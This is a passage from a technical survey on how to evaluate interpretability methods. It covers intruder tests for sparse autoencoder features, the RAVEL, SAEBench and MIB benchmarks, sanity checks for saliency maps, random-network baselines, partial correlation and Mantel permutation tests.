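Paulo and Belrose did the intruder test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the examples came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated with theirs at 0.86 and 0.69.

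These figures support using a language model as the judge, but the human evidence is limited. The raters were the researchers, who knew what the test was for, and they usually saw only 10 to 20 sets of examples per feature. With ten sets, a score of 65% has a standard error of 15 percentage points, so the test is better for comparing groups of features than single ones. The choice of judge also matters, since the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time.

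A version that takes less compute measures the similarity of the texts with a small embedding model, much as DreamSim does for images. Its results were mostly close to chance, and they correlated with the human scores at only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding mostly reflects the text as a whole, not the marked words. Automatic similarity is a good substitute for human judgment only if it is sensitive to the property that activates the feature.

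Intruder detection can also give high scores to polysemantic features. Suppose a feature responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and the judge recognises both perfectly. The four real examples all show the same concept in 1/8 of sets and split two and two in 3/8. In both cases, the intruder is the only text that matches no other. In the remaining half, the examples split three to one, so one real example also matches no other text and the judge has to guess between it and the intruder. The expected accuracy is 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 = 75%, which is higher than the average in the experiment.

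Paulo and Belrose also tested sets in which all five texts activated the feature, but one activated it at a different strength. When four texts came from the strongest tenth and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. If the features were on–off detectors of one concept, its accuracy should have been close to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Weak activations often seem to mean something different from strong ones, so a name based on the strongest examples may not fit the rest.

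### Changing one attribute of a city

None of these tests shows that the network uses the concept. RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), tests whether a language model does by changing its activations. It covers five kinds of thing, including 3,552 cities, each labelled with its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method identifies a feature as representing a city's continent. The test runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but sets that feature to the value it has for a prompt about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". The test then makes the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should remain "French".

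The Cause score is the percentage of prompts in which the chosen attribute changes correctly. The Isolation score is the percentage in which another attribute stays the same, averaged over the other attributes. The Disentangle score is the average of the two. For example, if the chosen attribute is continent and it changes correctly in 80% of prompts, while language stays the same in 90% and country in 50%, Isolation is 70% and Disentangle is 75%.

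Huang and colleagues tested several methods on the language model Llama 2 7B. One of them, distributed alignment search, learns a few directions in activation space from examples of how the output should change. Its multi-task version also learns from examples of what should stay the same.

| Method | New cities and other items | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
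| Principal component analysis | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1 | 65.6 |

These scores are weaker than they look, because a method that changed nothing would score about 50 overall. The test generally uses only prompts that the model answers correctly, so such a method would get about 0 for Cause and 100 for Isolation. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below 50. Since a method can get a middling Disentangle score without changing the attribute at all, papers should always report the Cause and Isolation scores as well.

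The ranking also favours methods trained for this test. The multi-task version was trained on the same two goals that RAVEL scores, although the test used cities or prompts that were not in its training data. The sparse autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, and a simple classifier then selected its features for each attribute.

Some methods may score low because the model itself does not fully separate two attributes, as Huang and colleagues point out. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble separating country from language and latitude from longitude, while language and continent were easier to separate. The labels can also conflict with logic. Moving Paris to Japan should also move it to Asia, but RAVEL counts the change of continent as an error. RAVEL is therefore most informative for attributes that can vary independently.

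### RAVEL in SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight tests, including RAVEL, to more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven types. For RAVEL, a trained mask selects which feature values to copy from one prompt to another, for example from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris. The RAVEL score therefore shows whether a suitable set of features exists, but not whether a person could find it without labels.

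The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns nested sets of features from a small general set to a large detailed one, separated labelled concepts best on RAVEL. It did slightly worse than other types of autoencoder on the traditional measures, which give higher scores for accurate reconstruction with few active features. Researchers who relied on those measures alone would have rejected it.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated several of SAEBench's tests on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. RAVEL's Disentangle score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of only 0.001, while the Cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Since Disentangle is the average of Cause and Isolation, Isolation must have risen by almost as much as Cause fell. The seeds seem to have produced different trade-offs between Cause and Isolation, and this variation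 is not visible in the combined score.

Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each. RAVEL's Disentangle score was one of seven measures out of 34 that clearly distinguished between the variants, while on its Cause score, a different variant did best in each of the three training runs. A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. Chanin checked other tests for this on artificial data with known features, but could not do so for RAVEL because it needs a real language model.

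Two other SAEBench tests did badly. Both remove the features most associated with a label. One checks whether this harms only the classifier for that label, and the other whether it removes a misleading cue, such as gender in a classifier of professions. With 500 features removed, both scores fell during training, as if the autoencoders were getting worse. Chanin recommends against using either test.

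### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so they should do better than methods that don't need them. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler baselines beat sparse autoencoders on several of SAEBench's tasks. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares methods more directly, using four tasks and five models. One of its two parts tests how well methods find where a model represents a variable needed for a task. As in RAVEL, it changes the proposed feature and checks whether the output changes as expected.

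Distributed alignment search did best, partly because it learns from labelled examples of the variable it has to find. The features of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons. This counts against autoencoders more than losing to distributed alignment search does, because neurons need no extra training and an autoencoder that separates concepts should have beaten them.

Later entries to the benchmark relied more on learned, supervised methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which covers a competition that used the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that transform the activations with non-linear functions. This suggests that some variables don't lie along straight directions in activation space. But a flexible transformation can also construct a variable that the model doesn't represent in that form. Running the same method on a network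 with random weights would show how much of its score comes from flexibility alone.

The evidence against sparse autoencoders is strongest for concepts that are already labelled. Even on models trained to follow known rules, sparse autoencoders failed to beat a judge given only inputs and decisions. A supervised method is therefore a better starting point for a known concept, with neurons as the baseline. The main attraction of sparse autoencoders is that they might find concepts nobody thought to label, but RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark can't test this.

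## Baselines, chance levels and tests of the score itself

Suppose a benchmark covers 200 bird species, and the similarities between a method's explanations have a rank correlation of 0.60 with the labelled similarities. This score alone doesn't show that the method works, because it could come from the photographs rather than the network, from luck, from one unusual network, or from settings that somebody chose because they raised the score. The checks below test these possibilities in turn.

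### Explanations that ignore the model

The easiest check is to score explanations that can't depend on the network, such as the raw pixels or an edge detector's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an edge detector's output looks strikingly like the heatmaps of some popular methods, although it uses neither a model nor training data. If the pixels score 0.50 on the bird benchmark and the edge detector scores 0.58, we learn almost nothing about the network from a method that scores 0.60. Such results are common. In Hanawa and colleagues' retrieval tests, for example, raw inputs did as well as the last hidden layer.

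Random heatmaps are a weak baseline, because any method that highlights the pictured object, such as a bird, will beat them. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) used random heatmaps for comparison in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, but noted that an edge detector would be more competitive.

### The model randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues also used a model randomisation test. It computes a heatmap for the trained network, gives the network random weights, computes a new heatmap for the same image with the same explanation method, and compares the two. The cascading version randomises the layers one after another, starting from the output. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't help anyone find out what the network learned.

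Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the layer-randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its heatmaps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. In a companion test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence for the answer.

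For integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the attributions. Suppose four pixels have attributions of 4, −3, 2 and −1 with the trained network, and 4, 3, −2 and −1 with the random one. The rank correlation is 1 without the signs and 0.2 with them. In the ImageNet experiment, the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, yet the outline of the bird remained visible in the heatmap. A benchmark that drops the signs from its explanation vectors should therefore drop them in this test too.

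### The dispute over the test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail a sanity check because of the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a correct heatmap for the trained network highlights it, and a heatmap for a random network may well do the same. They designed tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random network.

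Their evidence consists of example heatmaps rather than scores, but it shows that guided backpropagation's output depends on the network in at least some tasks. The same doesn't hold for ordinary photographs. Gevaert and colleagues repeated the test on eight standard image datasets, and guided backpropagation failed on all of them. Even if both heatmaps correctly outline the object, a user can't tell from them whether the network has learned anything.

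Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. One is that the checks can reward noise. A common measure of similarity between two heatmaps depends on their covariance, which is zero on average for unrelated noise, so a method that returned random numbers would get one of the best results. Noisy gradient methods benefit from this.

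The other objection is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the network's output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of such a network, its class scores still correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should have stayed partly the same.

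These objections are convincing against using the test to rank methods, which Binder and colleagues warn against, but less so against using it to reject them. Randomising every layer, as Gevaert and colleagues did, removes most of the second problem. A later version of the test, which *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) describes, reduces the first. It measures how much more complex the explanation becomes when the network is random:

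(complexity with random network − complexity with trained network) / complexity with trained network

If complexity rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. Pure noise is equally complex in both cases and gets about 0.

### Randomising the network behind a similarity score

Passing the heatmap test doesn't guarantee that a similarity score depends on the model. If random weights reversed the sign of every heatmap, every heatmap would change, but the cosine between any two would stay the same. The benchmark therefore has to recompute the entire score with random networks. Suppose five of them score between 0.46 and 0.52 on the birds and average 0.49. Training then accounts for about 0.11 of the trained network's 0.60. If they had averaged 0.59, the score would not measure what the network learned.

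Using several random networks is important because a single one may be unusual. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of graph networks that model the Earth system, randomised the weights with five seeds. It compared explanations from the trained network with those from the random networks, explanations from different random networks with each other, and both the trained and random networks' explanations with the raw input. The comparison between random networks shows how much agreement to expect without training, and the comparisons with the input show whether the explanation mostly copies the data.

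### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Learned concepts need the same baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description, then used it to decide whether the words marked in a text were the ones where the feature was active.

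In the largest model, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped, but the gap between them was clearer in small models. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the results fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that the apparent concepts in random networks come from individual words. A given word still enters a network with random weights as the same vector each time, so a feature can respond reliably to it. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but features in the random ones mostly kept responding to only one or a few words.

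The descriptions of the random network's features may well be correct, but they aren't evidence of learning. The problem doesn't arise everywhere, since Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but randomized parts of the autoencoder. They fixed either the directions its features represent or the patterns that activate them at random values, or let the directions move only slightly from a random start.

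| Test | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one attribute (RAVEL) | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These autoencoders still learned something. In the loosest version, a direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so training could add a perpendicular component of up to 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The results therefore show that good scores on these tests can't prove that trained features are meaningful, but not that the features are meaningless.

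Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Each type reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth recovered 43%.

### Removing raw resemblance

Random networks often score well because similar inputs produce similar activations whatever the weights. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of pairs of networks, using each layer's similarities between 20 small photographs. Two random networks scored 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, higher than the 0.95 for two trained networks that should have had much in common. After the researchers subtracted the part that input similarity could predict, the random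 pair scored 0.43 and the trained pair 0.72, so the trained pair was now more similar, as expected.

For a comparison with labels, the equivalent is partial correlation. It predicts both the explanation similarities and the labels from pixel similarity with a straight line, then correlates what is left of each. Suppose explanations correlate 0.60 with the labels and 0.80 with pixel similarity, and pixel similarity correlates 0.50 with the labels. Pixels alone would produce a correlation of 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 between explanations and labels, so the partial correlation is

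(0.60 − 0.80 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.80²) × (1 − 0.50²)) = 0.20 / 0.52 = 0.38

A clear association remains. If the pixel similarity of the photographs had correlated 0.70 with the labels, the result would have been 0.09, and that similarity could have explained nearly all the agreement. For rank correlations, the same formula applies to the ranks.

A high remainder can also mislead. If explanations correlate 0.62 with labels and 0.95 with pixels, the formula gives 0.54. But pixel similarity accounts for 90% of the variation in the explanation similarities, so the 0.54 describes only the other 10%. It is best to report all three correlations with the result.

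Pixel-by-pixel comparison misses the resemblance between two white birds in different corners of their photographs, so a benchmark should also try other measures of input similarity, such as overall colour. But if the network does recognise a species by its colour, a faithful explanation will resemble the input, and adjusting for that resemblance will remove credit it deserves. A low partial correlation therefore means that the benchmark can't distinguish a good explanation from a copy of the input, but it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

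Cui and colleagues' adjustment let them distinguish every related pair of trained networks from random pairs in the first four of eight blocks, but almost none in the later blocks.

### Shuffling class names

Even after accounting for the network and the pixels, a correlation may be due to chance. An ordinary significance test would treat the 19,900 pairs of species as independent observations, but they come from only 200 species. If all the photographs of one gull species are blurred, its explanation may be odd, and this would affect its similarities to all 199 other species.

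The Mantel test accounts for this. Nathan Mantel published it in 1967, and ecologists often use it to compare tables of distances. The test keeps every number in the explanation matrix but reassigns the class names at random, so the gull's whole row and column may now belong to a sparrow. It then recomputes the correlation with the labels, and repeats both steps many times. The p-value is the share of orderings, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. If none of 999 random shuffles reaches the real score of 0.60, the p-value is 1/1,000.

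Four classes have only 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings, including the real one, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04, however good the explanations are. Method 1 in the earlier example gets exactly this p-value, because none of the other 23 orderings matches its rank correlation of 0.94. Shuffling the six pairs separately would give 720 orderings, of which six score at least 0.94, for a p-value of 0.008. This is five times too small, because most of those orderings could never arise from renaming classes. Five classes have 120 orderings and a lowest possible p-value of 0.008, but a serious benchmark needs far more than five classes.

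The same reasoning applies to margins of error. To estimate how much a score might vary with other species, one should repeatedly draw 200 species at random from the 200, allowing repeats, build the pairs from each draw and recompute the score. Pairs of a species with itself have to be left out, since their similarity is 1 in both matrices. Drawing pairs instead of species would make the margin too narrow. Cui and colleagues tested whether pairs that share an item are dependent and found no problem. But their test compares only neighbouring entries in a list, and shuffling classes takes so little compute that there is no need to rely on the test.

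A low p-value can still reflect a trivial distinction. The method described earlier scored 0.86 by giving 1 to every pair within the group of four birds or the group of four cars, and 0 to every other pair. Of the 40,320 ways to order the eight classes, 1,152 keep the two groups intact and give the same score, so the p-value is 0.03. If birds are shuffled only with birds and cars only with cars, the score never changes and the p-value is 1, which shows that the method separates birds from cars but finds no differences within either group.

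### Whether rankings hold

Benchmarks are usually used to choose between methods, so the ranking has to hold when the images, the training run, the dataset or the network changes. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing. They treated each image as a rater ranking the explanation methods, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement between the rankings. They also checked whether different scores gave consistent results for the same heatmaps.

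One study examined the deletion test and similar scores on one network and four explanation methods. Details that papers often leave out, such as whether a removed pixel is replaced with the average colour or a random one, could change the results significantly. The scores could be unreliable for individual heatmaps, and different scores didn't seem to measure the same thing. Zhang and colleagues also found this kind of disagreement when they compared deletion tests with a network whose workings were known.

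Gevaert and colleagues extended this work to eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each, and found that results on one dataset need not carry over to another. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, passed the randomisation test on handwritten digits, the only data its developers had used for that test, but failed on other datasets. By most measures, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images, but DeepLIFT scored better on most of the digit images. The networks also differed between datasets, which may explain some of these reversals.

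Counting the images on which one method beats another is a useful addition to comparing average scores. A few images can give a method a much higher average even if it loses on nearly half of the test set.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, held the data fixed and varied the network. They applied 13 attribution methods to eight image networks, using the same 1,000 photographs, though two of the methods worked on only one network. One of their scores counts how often the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside a box around the object. These are some of the results:

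| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.90 |

ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and the other three are types of transformer. The rank correlation between two networks' rankings of the methods averaged 0.35, but was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. Shuffled rankings gave 0.00, with a spread of 0.06, so the rankings carry over to some extent, but not enough to choose a method for one network from results on another.

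Grad-CAM's score of 0.55 in the table is below chance, because the boxes are large and usually central, and a random point falls inside about 60% of the time. Nishankar and colleagues also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline, where a random heatmap scores 0.18. Grad-CAM scored 0.51 on Swin-B by this measure, compared with 1.00 when boxes were used. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary between noisy copies of an image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

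Another of their scores, which correlates attributions with the effect of changing pixels, couldn't separate the methods. The averages were between −0.07 and 0.09, while results for single images varied by about 0.23.

The study used one random seed, and its networks differ in size as well as design, so its results can't show which difference changed the rankings. It also removed the signs from all attributions, which may have put methods that rely on them at a disadvantage. As with the chest X-rays, part of the variation may come from the networks rather than the methods.

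Repeated training runs are the most neglected part of this check. Suppose one method leads another by 0.09, −0.03, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.10 on five networks that differ only in their random seed. The first network alone would suggest a clear win, but the average lead across all five is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.03, so the ranking is uncertain.

### Tuning to the score

Trying many settings for an explanation method and reporting the best score inflates the result. For example, a method that carries no information has a true score of 0. If its measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 unrelated settings will score 0.19 on average.

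Tuning can also improve a score without improving the explanations. Making all classes alike, or splitting concepts into many small ones, raises some of the scores in earlier sections. The randomisation test has a similar weakness. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a modified version of gradient times input whose explanations change much more than the original's when the weights are random. This may be a real improvement, but Binder and colleagues' result means that adding noise would also make a method's explanations change more, so passing the test doesn't show that they are better.

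Requiring good results on checks that reward different things helps exclude methods that would pass only one of them. For example, noise passes the randomisation test but has no correlation with labelled similarity, and a method that outlines the animal may match the labels but fails the randomisation test.

Held-out classes help prevent settings that suit particular species from inflating the reported score. With 200 species, one can choose the settings on 100 and report the score on the other 100. Each half has 4,950 pairs, and the remaining 10,000 pairs belong in neither score because they contain one species from each half. Close relatives should stay in the same half, because settings that suit the Shiny Cowbird will probably suit the Bronzed Cowbird too. If the score is 0.60 on the first half and 0.35 on the second, most of the difference is probably due to tuning, though a second random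 split should confirm this.

A held-out source of labels protects against a different problem, learning the quirks of one set of annotations. Researchers could tune a method on the bird attributes and test it on the taxonomy. Improvement on both is good evidence, but improvement on the attributes alone is harder to interpret because appearance and ancestry differ. Human judgements of how similar the birds look would therefore be a better second source. With either source, researchers must rerun the earlier checks after tuning, since the new settings may have raised the score by bringing the explanations closer to the pixels.

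### What a report should state

- What the labels describe, where they came from, and how many classes and pairs the score covers.
- The evidence that the network uses what the labels describe.
- The settings of the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey list the choices that matter for feature attributions, including what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input the method compares against.
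- The scores of raw inputs and of several random networks, next to the main score.
- The correlations with input similarity, and the partial correlation.
- The p-value from shuffling class names, and a margin of error from resampling classes.
- How the ranking of methods changed across images, training runs, datasets and networks.
- How many settings the researchers tried, and which classes and labels they used to choose between them.
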